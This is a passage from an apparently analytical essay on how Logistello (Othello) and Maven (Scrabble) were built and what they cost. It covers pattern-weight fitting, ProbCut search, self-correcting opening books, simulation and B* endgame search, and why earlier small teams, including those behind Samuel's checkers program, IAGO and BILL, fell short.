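Suppose Black wins the example position by 8 discs. The prediction was 3.5 discs too low, which is a reason to raise both weights. Other positions that share only the edge or only the diagonal help to show which weight was wrong. The computer goes through all the positions, averages the errors for each configuration, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce those errors, and starts again.

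In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions*, Buro reports fitting about 1.5 million weights to 11 million positions this way. The fit took 250 passes and about 30 hours on one 333 MHz Pentium II. Logistello used a very similar evaluation function when it played Murakami. The program searched about 1.7 times as fast on that PC as on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, so the same fit might have taken two days on the older machine. In *A Generalized Linear Evaluation Model* (2002), Buro reports a fit to 17 million positions that took six hours.

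Logistello's roughly 1.5 million weights follow from the sizes of its tables, which have about 167,000 entries for each stage of the game. A configuration and its mirror image should be worth the same, and counting each such pair once leaves about 114,000. Multiplying by 13 stages gives 1.48 million. In his 2000 survey, Buro puts the number at 1.2 million, perhaps because he left out configurations too rare to estimate.

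Rare configurations are the main danger in a fit of this size. With 11 million positions, an average configuration of the ten-square edge pattern appears about 110 times in each stage, but the common ones account for most of the appearances. A weight fitted to only two or three positions would mostly reflect chance. Buro suggests setting a configuration's weight to zero if it appears about four times or fewer, and fitting it normally from about 20 appearances. For counts in between, he suggests pooling the data from neighbouring stages.

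Before 1997, Buro estimated the tables by taking each configuration separately and calculating how often a player won from positions that contained it. He then used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of winning, to decide how much each whole pattern should count. In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, he tested logistic regression against two other statistical methods in a series of 1,400 games. With equal thinking times, it scored 62 per cent against one and 55 per cent against the other, but only the first result was statistically significant by his test.

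Separate estimates count some things twice. Suppose a corner is worth ten discs and belongs to two patterns. Separate estimates put the full ten discs in both tables, so the corner adds twenty to the score. Fitting the tables jointly aims for two weights that add up to ten. Giving each whole pattern its own weight can correct the double counting only roughly.

Buro switched to the joint fit in March 1997, five months before the match. The gain surprised him, because he had used the same patterns and training examples as before. In 140-game test matches at equal search depth, the old function scored 26 to 35 per cent against the new one. At the greatest depths he tested, the old function had to search two plies deeper to match the new one, which Buro estimates would require a computer about ten times as fast.

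Larger patterns helped much less. After the match, Buro tried adding patterns of 16 squares, and the best of the new versions won about 56 per cent of the points against its predecessor. Adding more than one of these patterns slowed the program down too much to be worthwhile.

### Where the positions came from

Buro got his first large collection of positions by having programs play each other. Over two years, early versions of Logistello and a program called REV, written by his colleague Igor Đurđanović, played about 60,000 games. The games covered every seven-move opening, most of which gave one side an advantage.

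The lopsided games were useful for estimating the value of a corner. The early programs had just five to ten minutes of thinking time and sometimes fell into traps that lost them a corner. Buro points out that he could not have estimated a corner's value sensibly without such mistakes. Strong players rarely give up a corner for nothing, so corners would seem to matter little in a collection of only their games.

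He labelled every position with the final result of its game. That label can be wrong if a player made a mistake later, so the programs solved the games from 20 moves before the end. He also occasionally had newer versions search the collection for obvious errors and correct them. Finally, he joined all the games into one tree and passed the results back from the ends. If one move in a position had led to a loss but another to a win, the position counted as a win for the player to move.

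Each game took roughly 10 to 20 minutes and produced about 42 new positions, so 60,000 games produced 2.5 million. That comes to 10,000 to 20,000 hours of play, which would have taken one workstation, running day and night, between one year and a little over two.

In July 1997, Buro added positions from corrected games in the opening book and generated rare ones to fill gaps in the tables. He also recommends taking random positions from inside the search. Most of the moves a search examines are bad, so the evaluation function has to judge many positions that sensible players would never reach. A deeper search can label these positions. Since such labels are most reliable near the end of the game, he suggests fitting the evaluation function for the last stage first, using it to label positions from the stage before, and continuing backwards. The Chinook team built its endgame databases in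 a similar order, but those databases held exact results, while most of these labels are estimates.

The figure of 17 million positions is for the version Buro released in 2002. The version that beat Murakami probably used fewer, since Buro still gave 11 million in a paper he wrote after the match.

Buro says in the match FAQ that Logistello taught itself to play. That is a fair description of how it got its weights, but he chose the patterns himself after many experiments with their accuracy and speed. It took him years to work out which million weights to set, and a computer could then set them in a few days.

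### Skipping lines with ProbCut

Alpha-beta search skips only lines that cannot change the choice of move, while ProbCut also skips lines that probably won't change it. This works because a shallow search of a position usually gives about the same score as a deep one if the evaluation function is reasonably good.

Buro measured how close the two scores are by running both searches on a large number of positions and fitting a straight line:

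deep score = *a* × shallow score + *b* + error

The errors average zero, and their standard deviation σ measures how large they typically are. If they follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are within σ of zero.

At many points in a search, the program only needs to know whether a position is worth at least some bound β. If it is, the opponent has a better option earlier and will avoid the position, so its exact value doesn't matter. ProbCut first runs the shallow search and skips the deep one if

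*a* × shallow score + *b* ≥ β + *t* × σ

The threshold *t* is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction has to clear the bound.

In an invented example, the slope *a* is 1, the offset *b* is 0, σ is 4 discs, the bound is 10 and the threshold is 1.5. The safety margin is 1.5 × 4 = 6 discs, so the program skips the deep search if the shallow score is 16 or more. At exactly 16, the cut is wrong only if the deep score would be more than 1.5 standard deviations below the prediction, which has about a 7 per cent chance. The chance of error is smaller at higher shallow scores. A matching test skips the deep search for positions that look too bad to matter.

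The check takes very little computation. Buro's first version used a four-ply search to predict the result of an eight-ply search. With ten legal moves at every turn and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search visits about 200 final positions at four plies and 20,000 at eight. The check therefore saves about 99 per cent of the work when it succeeds and adds about 1 per cent when it fails.

A lower threshold saves more time but also cuts more lines that matter. There is no obvious way to calculate the best balance, so Buro found it by experiment. *Multi-ProbCut Search* (Buro, 2002) describes tournaments in which versions with different thresholds played a version without ProbCut. A threshold of about 1.5 did best, and 1.0 was almost as good.

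Multi-ProbCut followed in October 1996. It applies the check at many search depths, up to a five-ply search that predicts the result of a 17-ply one. It uses a threshold of 1.0 in the opening and 1.5 in the middle game. It also starts each check with a very shallow search and gradually deepens it, which identifies hopeless positions sooner.

| Players | Games | Score of the first |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCut against full search | 70 | 74% |
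| Multi-ProbCut against ProbCut | 140 | 72% |
| Multi-ProbCut against full search | Not given | About 80% |

In the same time as full search, Multi-ProbCut searched five to seven plies deeper along the lines it selected. It played as well as full search with one twenty-fifth of the thinking time. Buro gained much less from faster computers. By his rough estimate in *Tournament Results*, a 200 MHz Pentium Pro was 3.5 times as fast as the workstation on which Logistello played in 1993.

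Multiplying this 25 by the factor of ten from the new evaluation function would not give a reliable combined gain, because Buro measured the two gains under different conditions. They also depend on each other, because a more accurate evaluation function makes the shallow search a better predictor.

He used the same idea near the end of the game. The program predicted the final result from a shallow search, skipped lines that looked settled, and repeated the search with a stricter threshold as time allowed. This solved most positions at least four plies earlier than a conventional endgame search, with high confidence but not certainty.

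### An opening book that corrects itself

A program that always plays the same moves can lose the same game over and over, since the opponent only has to repeat what worked last time. Buro's book was meant to prevent this without any help from a human expert. It worked as follows:

1. Put all the games played so far into a tree and mark the end of each with its result.
2. At every position in the tree, evaluate the moves that have not yet occurred there, and add the best of them with its estimated score.
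3. Pass the values back to the starting position, assuming that each player always chooses the better branch.
4. Follow the best line. If it ends in an untried move, play on from there and add the new game to the tree.

Suppose Logistello once played move A in some position and lost by six discs. The best untried move, B, has an estimated score of −1, so the program plays B next time. If B loses by ten discs, the program goes back to A, unless another untried move has an estimated score above −6.

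The book also lets Logistello copy an opponent's winning moves. If Logistello loses to a line as Black, it can play the same line as White in a later game, and the opponent has to find an answer to their own moves. Buro notes that even an otherwise stronger opponent can get into trouble this way.

Self-play can keep extending such a book as long as computers are available. On his page *Logistello*, Buro writes that the book contained about 23,000 games and that several machines were working on it all day. In April 1997 he recomputed the entire book with the new evaluation function. The collection of games he later released has about 37,000 lines.

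The book could cover a large part of a game. *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* records that in the second game against Nakajima, in July 1997, the program stayed in its book until move 29, almost halfway to a full board. In 1995, Logistello lost a decisive tournament game to the program Eclipse after its operator started it with an incomplete book, in which several lines had no evaluation.

### Speed and the match computer

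Logistello became much faster between 1993 and 1997, and only part of this came from new hardware.

| Computer | Year | Positions per second in the middle game | Speed of the computer (486 PC = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun SPARC-10 | 1993 | 16,000 | 4 |
| Pentium Pro, 200 MHz | 1997 | 160,000 | 14 |
| DEC Alpha 500 | 1997 | 280,000 | 23 |

The Pentium Pro was 3.5 times as fast as the Sun, yet Logistello searched ten times as many positions on it. That leaves a factor of about three for better code and a quicker evaluation function. Buro's ratings of the computers are only rough estimates, but the Alpha figures support this result because they also give a factor of three.

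With 30 minutes a side on the Pentium Pro, the program searched every line 10 to 15 plies deep and followed selected lines 18 to 23 plies deep. It could usually work out who would win when 22 to 26 squares were still empty.

Sources disagree about which computer played Murakami. In his survey three years later, Buro says it was a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. His page *About the players*, written just before the match, gives 233 MHz, as does Althoefer, who reported the scores during the match. Althoefer may have taken the figure from Buro, since he pointed readers to Buro's match pages. The *Match Rules* also allowed NEC to replace the hardware during play, so a figure from before the match isn't conclusive.

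The 233 MHz figure still seems more likely, because both sources for it date from the time of the match. A 200 MHz chip running above its rated speed would fit all the accounts, but this is a guess. The difference would have had little effect on the games. If an extra ply takes about three times as much computing, a 17 per cent faster computer searches only about a seventh of a ply deeper.

Both versions describe an ordinary PC, and the program needed only 32 megabytes of memory. Logistello won all six games without the faster Alpha that Buro had been running it on since May.

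### Person-years and money

Buro published no count of the hours he spent on Logistello, but anything from three to six person-years would fit what he recorded, compared with roughly ten for Chinook. Full-time work from the beginning of 1991 to the end of 1997 would come to seven person-years, which is surely too high, because the log has only first experiments for 1991 and a doctoral student or researcher normally has other duties. If he spent a quarter of his time on Logistello in 1991, two-thirds from 1992 to 1994, and half from 1995 to 1997, the total would be 3.75 person-years.

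Buro may have needed even less work to pass the best humans. On the same assumptions, he had put in 2.25 person-years by the end of 1994. Logistello was winning most computer tournaments by then, but a human player had tied with it in one of them, so it is unclear whether it was already superhuman.

At the $50,000 per person-year assumed for Chinook, 3.75 person-years would cost about $190,000. The university and then NEC presumably paid most of this as Buro's salary.

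The computing is harder to price, because Buro doesn't give the cost of any machine. The 60,000 early games took one to two machine-years, or slightly more. The 1,400 games that compared statistical methods ran on seven Sun workstations and would have taken nine days at most. If each of the 23,000 games in the book took an hour, the book needed another 2.6 machine-years. Allowing for repeated work, the total may have been five to ten machine-years. At an assumed $15,000 for a workstation and an assumed life of three years, the computing would have cost $25,000 to $50,000. The extra spending was probably much lower, since the university and NEC could use machines they already had.

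| Resource | Supplied by | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Buro's time until the move | University of Paderborn | About 2.5 person-years |
| Buro's time after the move | NEC | About 1.25 person-years |
| Workstations for early games and tests | Probably Paderborn | One to two machine-years, or slightly more |
| Computers for the opening book | Paderborn, then NEC | Perhaps three machine-years or more |
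| Match computer | NEC | One PC |
| REV and advice on Othello programs | Igor Đurđanović | Unknown |
| Advice on statistics | Buro's wife, Karen | Unknown |

The last two rows count only towards full cost. Đurđanović contributed substantially, because his program helped produce the games used for the first pattern tables, and Buro says their discussions considerably improved both men's programs.

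Both institutions, first Paderborn and later NEC, also hosted an Othello server on which programs from different countries could play each other over the internet. Most of Logistello's tournaments took place on it, which saved travel costs and gave Buro a steady supply of strong opponents. He credits much of the progress in computer Othello during those years to the competition and open discussion between programmers.

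## How did one programmer build Maven?

Brian Sheppard spent months typing and proofreading a dictionary for Maven, while training its evaluation function took a day. Chinook and Logistello required little typing, or somebody else had already done it, but computers ran for years to produce their endgame databases and self-play games.

### From hobby to Hasbro

Sheppard started writing Scrabble programs in 1983, a year before he finished his degree, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Brian Sheppard*. From 1986 he divided his time between Maven and a chess program, which took him nine years and three complete move generators to bring up to a competitive speed. No employer or grant appears in the record before the mid-1990s, so the work was presumably a hobby until then.

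He then turned it into a product. The games database LaunchBox lists Sheppard Company as the developer and publisher of Maven for Macintosh and Windows. MobyGames' credits page for Brian Sheppard dates the Windows version to 1995. *Scrabble CD-ROM Word Lists*, a programmer's account of decoding Hasbro's later Scrabble games, says Maven was released as shareware about a year earlier.

Hasbro's first Scrabble CD-ROM, released in 1996, used Maven. Hasbro hired Sheppard to lead the programming, and he withdrew his own version from sale. According to LaunchBox, Hasbro bought the rights to the engine, but according to MobyGames it licensed the engine and much of the design. The difference would affect who owned Maven afterwards. Neither database gives a price. By the time of the 1998 matches, Sheppard was employed by a games company.

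### The word list

Sheppard considers finding high-scoring plays the most important skill in Scrabble. Maven finds every legal play, so it needs a list of every legal word. Sheppard could not get a computerised list at the time, so he bought the *Official Scrabble Players Dictionary* from a local bookstore and started typing in the words.

He invented a shorthand that halved the typing. A small program expanded the entry "v assert -or -ors" into ASSERT, ASSERTED, ASSERTING, ASSERTS, ASSERTOR and ASSERTORS. He then checked the 95,000-word list statistically and found that he had left out 2 per cent of the words (about 1,900) and misspelled 1 per cent (about 950). After proofreading, he checked the words that matter most, such as the two-letter words and those with J, Q, X or Z, against printed lists. Several years later he met someone who had done the same job, and comparing the two lists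 revealed eight remaining errors in his.

The dictionary's main entries stop at eight letters, so Sheppard took the longer words from *Webster's 10th Collegiate Dictionary*, this time with a scanner. That edition appeared in 1993, so unless he has misremembered which one he used, he was still adding to the word list seven years after Maven's first tournament.

*Scrabble CD-ROM Word Lists* counts 172,083 words that Hasbro's 1996 game accepts. Of these, 4,270 have more than 15 letters and cannot fit on the board, and the longest has 28. Presumably nobody had filtered out the long entries that came with the larger dictionary.

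Maven stores its words in a *directed acyclic word graph*, a compressed form that Andrew Appel and Guy Jacobson described in 1988. Words with the same beginnings or endings share those letters. Written out, BAR, BAT, CAR, CAT and their plurals take 28 letters, but the graph needs only six. B and C both lead to the same A, which leads to R or T, and both of those lead to the same S. Marks on R, T and S show that a word may end there. *SCRABBLE AND MAVEN* reports that the graph shrinks a full dictionary from 780,000 bytes to 175,000, small enough for a home computer of the 1980s. The graph also saves time, because the program can drop an attempt as soon as no word continues from the letters placed so far.

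A position has over 700 legal plays on average, and a player holding both blanks can have more than 5,000. Maven lists them all with their scores.

### The letters left behind

The highest-scoring play isn't always the best, because a player keeps the unused tiles for the next turn. Sheppard started from a simple sum:

evaluation = score + value of the letters kept + position

He knew no expert players and had none of their writings, so he worked out the terms himself. The position term covers what a play opens up or closes off on the board. He left it out because he reasoned that both players can use an opening, so the effects mostly cancel. The one exception was a play that gives the opponent direct access to a triple-word square, which he calculated was usually worth less than three points.

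The value of the kept letters mattered much more. The first version of Maven used about 100 patterns to estimate it: a value for each letter and the blank, corrections for holding two or more of the same letter, and a correction for holding Q and U together. The last correction is necessary because Q and U are poor tiles alone but good together. Logistello used about 15,000 times as many weights.

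Maven learned the values of tiles by playing against itself. It adjusted each value so that its evaluation better predicted the points still to come. If a player who kept a Q went on to do worse than predicted, the value of the Q went down. Better values led to better play, which produced better data for the next adjustment.

In *Analysing games using Maven*, the British player Pete Finley lists such values for the international word list, which is larger than the American one Maven was built for. A blank is worth 25 points, an S 8, a Z 5, an E 2, a U −4, a V −6 and a Q −9.

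A player holding E, I, N, Q, R, S and T could play QI for 26 points or INERT for 30, but INERT leaves the Q on the rack.

| Play | Points | Letters kept | Value of the letters kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QI | 26 | E, N, R, S, T | 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 8 + 0 = 11.5 | 37.5 |
| INERT | 30 | Q, S | −9 + 8 = −1 | 29 |

QI is better by 8.5 points, although it scores four fewer. The letters left on the rack give the player a good chance of using all seven tiles next turn for the 50-point bonus.

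Sheppard's claim that one day of this training was enough to surpass the champions of the time is plausible. Maven took about a second to generate the plays for one turn on early hardware, so a day of self-play would give about 86,000 turns, or 3,500 games of 25 turns each. If the points still to come in a game vary by 60 either way, an average over 3,500 games would be accurate to about one point (60/√3,500). Estimates for rare patterns would be less certain, but Maven had only 100 or so values to estimate, so most of the patterns occur often.

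Sheppard soon added terms that depend on what is still in the bag. For example, an A is normally better to keep than an I, but if seven As and only two Is remain, a player who keeps the A is likely to draw another. He also added a term for the balance of vowels and consonants, and over the years the number of patterns grew to well over 400.

Sheppard learned what he could leave out of Maven by playing it against experts. They had told him it was very important to block or open the board, and to play differently when ahead or behind. Maven did neither and still played at championship level. Sheppard concluded that these things might matter, but much less than scoring points and keeping good letters. He also claims that nearly every rule experts held before Maven has since proved false. I would discount that somewhat, because he doesn't list the rules and was judging his own program's rivals.

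### Trying the moves out

The sum above gives each letter a general value regardless of the board, while simulation tests the candidate moves on the actual board. The idea of using simulation came partly from Ron Tiekert, a leading player, who had studied Scrabble by playing out single positions dozens of times by hand and writing down the results. He suggested that Maven could do the same overnight.

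In the early part of the game, the process goes as follows:

1. List all legal plays and keep the best ten by score and letters kept.
2. Deal the opponent a set of tiles from those not yet seen.
3. Make each of the ten plays in turn and continue for a few plies, with both sides using the simple evaluation.
4. Record how far ahead or behind the player is, counting the value of the letters kept.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times and choose the play with the best average.

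In step 2, Maven gives the opponent a balanced and promising rack more often than a random draw would, as Pena explains. It does this because strong players hold on to good letters.

How far can such an average be trusted? Suppose the results for one play have a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of the average over *n* trials is then

35/√*n* = 35/√1,000 ≈ 1.1 points

The error in the difference between two plays is larger, about 1.6 points after 1,000 trials if the program simulates them separately. A five-point lead would then be convincing, but a one-point lead would mean little. Halving the error takes four times as many trials.

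Maven needs fewer trials to reduce the error because it tests every play against the same racks. If the opponent has a strong rack in one trial, it hurts the results of all the candidate plays, so the comparison stays fair. If the results of two plays have a correlation of 0.8, the error in their difference falls from 1.6 points to 0.7, which would otherwise take about five times as many trials. The program also runs more trials on the plays that are doing well and drops those that have clearly fallen behind.

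Simulating ten candidate moves 1,000 times each, three plies deep, takes 30,000 turns. At one second per turn, a single move would take more than eight hours, so on Maven's first hardware simulation was useful only for studying a position overnight. To choose a move in two minutes, the program would have to generate about 250 turns a second, or somewhat fewer if it dropped bad plays early. Computers were fast enough by the mid-1990s, and Maven began to use simulation in competitive games.

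Looking further ahead would have helped little. Players replace their tiles quickly, so the effect of one choice soon fades, while luck keeps widening the spread of results. If a longer simulation raised the spread from 35 points to 50, it would need twice as many trials for the same accuracy. If each trial also took twice as long, the total work would quadruple.

The harder problem was the shortlist, because Maven can never choose a play that isn't on it. When nine or fewer tiles remain in the bag, the program therefore adds the plays with the highest immediate score, plays that make a bonus harder for the opponent, and plays that an evaluator for this stage recommends, giving 20 to 30 candidates. Sheppard spent years tuning this evaluator before it stopped blundering almost every time.

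A move from Maven's twelfth game against Adam Logan in 1998 shows what simulation can add. With six tiles left in the bag, Maven could play GOX for 36 points or AX for 25. Both plays added only an X to letters already on the board, so both kept the same six tiles, and the sum of score and kept letters would have favoured GOX by 11 points. Maven played AX, and the reason must lie in the position on the board, which Sheppard had left out of his sum. He had not needed to write rules for it because the simulated games included its effects.

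### The end of the game

Once the bag is empty, each player can work out the other's tiles by subtraction, and luck no longer plays a part. Early versions of Maven were weak at this stage. They failed to block a good spot for the opponent, or left themselves unable to play their last tiles.

Alpha-beta search, the obvious method for such a position, was far too slow. In a later article on endgames, adapted from his thesis, Sheppard puts the average number of legal plays at 200. Even with perfect move ordering, a four-ply search would visit about 80,000 final positions (2 × 200² − 1), which would take 22 hours at one second each. Maven had time for about 120 positions, too few to look at each of its own plays once. An endgame can also last 14 plies when one player is stuck with a Q. The best plan then is often to play one tile at a time while the other player has to pass, so the highest-scoring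 plays are usually bad.

Sheppard had read nearly everything published on search, and he chose B*, a method Hans Berliner had invented. B* keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each play. It stops as soon as one play's lower bound is at least as high as every other play's upper bound, even if the plays' exact values are still unknown.

In an invented endgame, the bounds show how far ahead each play will leave the player at the end:

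| Play | First bounds | After examining replies to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 to 20 | 16 to 19 |
| B | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| C | −3 to 8 | −3 to 8 |

At first, A could turn out worse than B. The program examines the opponent's replies to A and finds that A is worth at least 16. Since B can't be worth more than 15, the program stops without examining the replies to B or C. If the replies had made A look worse, it would have turned to B next. B* therefore examines only a small number of positions, concentrating on the plays still in contention.

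The weak point is that Maven estimates the bounds. They are right in the great majority of positions, but a wrong one can lead to a wrong choice. If time is left after the search finishes, the program widens all the bounds by a point and searches again, which gradually exposes the errors, smallest first.

Sheppard admitted in his thesis that B* failed in some endgames, according to Cesar's Blog's *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques* (2023). The blogger, a tournament player, wanted a guaranteed answer to an endgame he had lost in 2019. Early versions of his alpha-beta program, which used many techniques from chess, ran for hours and exhausted his computer's memory. A later version took four and a half minutes to find that the best line still lost by three points. So B* was a good compromise for a slow computer, and brute force became practical only decades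 later.

Maven can also use something close to brute force when one tile is left in the bag, which happens in almost half of all games. The player can't see eight tiles, seven on the opponent's rack and one in the bag, so there are at most eight cases to consider. Maven can nearly always play out all eight for every legal play and count the wins.

### How many points each side gives away

Maven's mistakes in the 1998 match against Logan, about nine points a game to his 40, came from three sources.

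| Cause | Points lost over 14 games | Per game |
|---|---|---|
| Seven missed chances to exchange a few tiles | 69 | 4.9 |
| Programming errors | 48 | 3.4 |
| Smaller mistakes | 6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 123 | 8.8 |

Sheppard later corrected the programming errors. A version that also considered exchanging tiles would lose less than a point a game by this measure, leaving hardly any room for improvement.

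Other strong players have used Maven to count the points they lose by not making the best play. For each turn, they simulate the likely plays and subtract the average result of their own play from that of the best one. If the best play averages 36.55 points and theirs averages 32.44, they lost 4.11. Finley wrote in 2005 that he lost about 95 points a game in tournaments, while two stronger players, David Webb and Andrew Fisher, lost around 70 and 55. Losses in recent finals of the world championship and another major event had averaged about 50. These players used the international word list, where losses tend to be higher, so Logan's 40 is in line with theirs.

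The method makes people look a little worse than they are. Suppose five plays are equally good and each play's average has an independent error of 1.1 points. The highest of the five averages will be about 1.3 points too high, so a player who chose any of the five will seem to have lost that much on average. Over 12 turns this could add 15 points to the apparent loss. Using the same racks for all the plays reduces the effect. The effect can't explain a loss of 95 points, but it could account for a noticeable part of a loss of 50.

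There is less evidence about how much each part of Maven contributed. Sheppard's magazine article doesn't give the number of points each component added. He did say that choosing the top play by its score and the letters it keeps, without simulation, is already championship-calibre Scrabble. He described combining several shortlists as "massive overkill".

If so, the word list, the complete list of plays and 100 or so values accounted for most of Maven's strength. People find it hard to spot every play. Seven different tiles can be arranged in 5,040 ways. *SCRABBLE AND MAVEN* points out that someone checking one arrangement a second would need more than an hour, while a personal computer could check them all in less than a second. Experts recognise words instead, and they are very good at it. But a player who overlooks a play worth ten extra points on every third turn loses 40 points over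 12 turns, as much as Logan did.

Maven also counts the unseen tiles and recalls words without error. It didn't need to search as deeply as Chinook, because luck limits how far ahead a Scrabble player can plan. Sheppard wrote in his 2002 journal paper, quoted on the same page, that "design, testing, and quality control" contributed more to Maven than any grand concept of artificial intelligence.

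An advantage of 31 points a game is still small compared with the effect of luck in drawing tiles. If luck gives the score difference between equal players a standard deviation of 100 points, a player with this advantage wins about 62 per cent of games. That is an average of 8.7 wins in 14 games, close to the nine that Maven won.

### Person-years and money

Sheppard's article gives only one figure for labour, "several man-months of data entry". Any estimate of the rest depends on assumptions about his working week.

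| Work | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Scrabble programs, 1983–85 | 5 hours a week | 0.4 |
| Typing and checking the word list | Three to six months full-time | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maven, 1986–95 | 10 hours a week | 2.5 |
| Maven at Hasbro, 1996 to mid-1998 | Half-time | 1.25 |
| Total | | About 4.5 |

The ten years of hobby work are the least certain part of the estimate. At five hours a week, the total would be a little over three person-years, and at twenty it would be seven. Some of the work at Hasbro must also have gone into the product rather than into stronger play. Still, the likely range is close to Logistello's three to six person-years and well below Chinook's ten.

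At $50,000 per person-year, 4.5 person-years would cost $225,000, but almost all of the first three-quarters was Sheppard's unpaid evening work, which counts only towards the full cost. Before 1996, he paid only for a dictionary and his computers. He doesn't name the computers, but three home computers at an assumed $3,000 each would have cost $9,000. Half of his time at Hasbro would add about $60,000 in salary. Sales of Maven brought some money back, but no sales figures are available. The amount Hasbro paid for the engine is also unavailable, but it was income for Sheppard and wouldn't count as a cost of building Maven.

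Sheppard borrowed less than the other two programmers. The dictionary's editors had already decided which words are legal, and Tiekert had the idea of playing positions out. Experts also helped without pay. Sheppard published game commentaries that Maven had generated, partly so that strong players would point out errors in the commentaries.

How much of this effort it took to pass the best humans depends on when Maven passed them. On the same assumptions, Sheppard had put in about one person-year, worth $50,000, by the December 1986 tournament. His claim about the evaluation function would support that early date, but the early versions' serious endgame mistakes count against it. If Maven passed the best humans only once it could simulate during play, in the mid-1990s, the effort was a little over three person-years.

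## Why did earlier small teams fall short?

The teams that built the predecessors of Chinook, Logistello and Maven were about as small, but none of their programs clearly surpassed the best humans. Small team size therefore cannot explain the success of the 1990s programs. By then computers were faster and cheaper, more methods had been published, and a few people were putting in more hours. The record allows a rough attempt to separate these explanations.

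| Program | Built by | Computer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1950s and 1960s | Arthur Samuel, IBM | IBM 704, later a 7094 | One win over a good local player |
| Duke checkers program, late 1970s | A small university team | Unknown | Beat Samuel's program |
| IAGO (Othello), 1980–81 | Paul Rosenbloom, Carnegie Mellon | DECSystem 2060 | 8–0 against other programs |
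| BILL (Othello), late 1980s | Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan, Carnegie Mellon | Unknown | One win over the top-rated American |
| Scrabble move generator, 1988 | Andrew Appel and Guy Jacobson | Unknown | No known match against a champion |

### Checkers before Chinook

Samuel experimented with checkers for about 15 years, starting in the mid-1950s, according to *How Checkers Was Solved*. He cared more about making a program that learned than a strong one. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* says the program had played thousands of games against itself by 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut.

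That win showed very little about the program's strength. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Schaeffer's analysis of the game. Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut title, which no recognised master had ever held, although IBM had called him one of the country's foremost players. The game was a draw until he moved the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Chinook later found, with only an 11-ply search, that this move lost. Nine moves after Nealey's mistake, Samuel's program blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

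In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, four against each.

Propp explains that the program's learning stalled at about the time of the Nealey game because it could change how much each feature of a position counted, but couldn't invent new features or allow for how two features affect each other. This is only part of the answer, because Chinook's evaluation function was also a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, and its weights weren't learned.

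The Duke team did better, though nobody knows by how much. Its program beat Samuel's in a short match, and in January 1980 Scientific American reported that two of the program's own authors ranked it about tenth in the world. Tinsley replied that such programs considered a lot of moves but did not see much. Attempts to arrange a match with him failed, and the team quietly retired the program.

### Othello and Scrabble before the 1990s

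Rosenbloom had played about ten games of Othello when he started work on IAGO, and he knew little about game programs. In *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (1981), he estimates that the whole project took one person about five months.

An early version of Rosenbloom's Othello program entered a tournament in June 1980 and lost to both human players, the world champion Hiroshi Inoue and the American champion Jonathan Cerf. It valued discs mainly by the squares they stood on. Against Inoue it ran out of legal moves, and he made six in a row. Rosenbloom rewrote the evaluation function around stability and mobility, and in January 1981 the new version won all eight of its games in a field of twenty programs. One win was lucky, because its opponent Aldaron had a certain win until the second-to-last move.

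Cerf, by then world champion, wrote that the top programs were "equal (if not superior) to the best human players", and he declined to play one. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* say that IAGO never played championship-level humans, but that is true only of the improved version.

Rosenbloom compared IAGO with expert players by running it over the two games of the 1980 world championship match. In the last 15 moves, where the program could work out the exact result, Cerf gave away 0.6 discs a move and his opponent, Takuya Mimura, gave away 2.7. So IAGO was better than both finalists at the end of a game. Before that point it chose the same move as they did half the time, which is hard to interpret because the disagreements could mean that IAGO was either worse or better than they were.

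A tournament player was less flattering in *Othello Game in C with Lookahead*, an online discussion from around 1986. He wrote that he knew many people who could beat all but the best three or four programs in the world. His claim leaves open whether anyone could beat those few.

BILL was probably one of them. Lee was also finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he built a speech recognition system, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, so he was not working on BILL full time. In a short note on computer Othello from about 1992, Souris says that BILL 3.0 searched an average of 8 plies ahead in the middle game. It learned its evaluation function from data, as Logistello later did. Souris also reports that it beat Brian Rose, the highest-rated American player, by 56–8.

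Taken at face value, that result would mean programs passed the best Othello players years before Logistello met Murakami. But it comes from a single game, since the score adds up to 64 discs, a full board. Souris doesn't date the game. The web page *insightful ai facts* gives 1989 without citing a source, but that year is plausible because Lee and Mahajan published their main paper on BILL in 1990.

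A single win is weak evidence that a player is stronger, since a player who is only as strong as his opponent wins half the time. The 48-disc margin adds little to that evidence, even though Logistello's biggest win over Murakami was by 46, because lopsided scores are common in Othello. In the 1981 tournament, the average margin between programs was 28 discs, with a standard deviation of 16, so 48 is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

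Rose knew what he was facing because he had written a program himself, which the Chess Programming Wiki's *1st Computer Olympiad* lists in fourth place in 1989. It is less clear whether he was close to the best in the world. The World Othello Federation's *WOC history* does not include him among the 36 players it lists for the eleventh round of that year's world championship.

Othello programs probably became superhuman between 1993 and 1997, though 1989 is a real possibility. If BILL was already superhuman in 1989, then at least one of the earlier small teams succeeded, with two people working part-time.

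Appel and Jacobson were solving a different problem, how to find every legal Scrabble play quickly. Their published method lists plays and their scores but doesn't evaluate which letters are worth keeping. Sheppard had already added values for kept letters to Maven by December 1986, when it won eight games out of ten. Appel and Jacobson's article appeared more than a year later, so it can't explain Maven's early strength.

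### Faster machines or better methods?

An experiment with IAGO helps to separate the two. Alpha-beta search works best if it tries good moves first, so Rosenbloom compared several ways of guessing which moves those are, using the same six positions. With the crudest ordering, each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.6. With the best one, it multiplied the work by 4.1. At IAGO's usual depth of 6.3 plies, the difference comes to

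(5.6 / 4.1)^6.3 ≈ 7

A program with the crude ordering would have needed a computer about seven times as fast to search as deeply. Without alpha-beta search, the program would have had to visit about 1.9 million final positions, instead of about 10,000, to look that far ahead.

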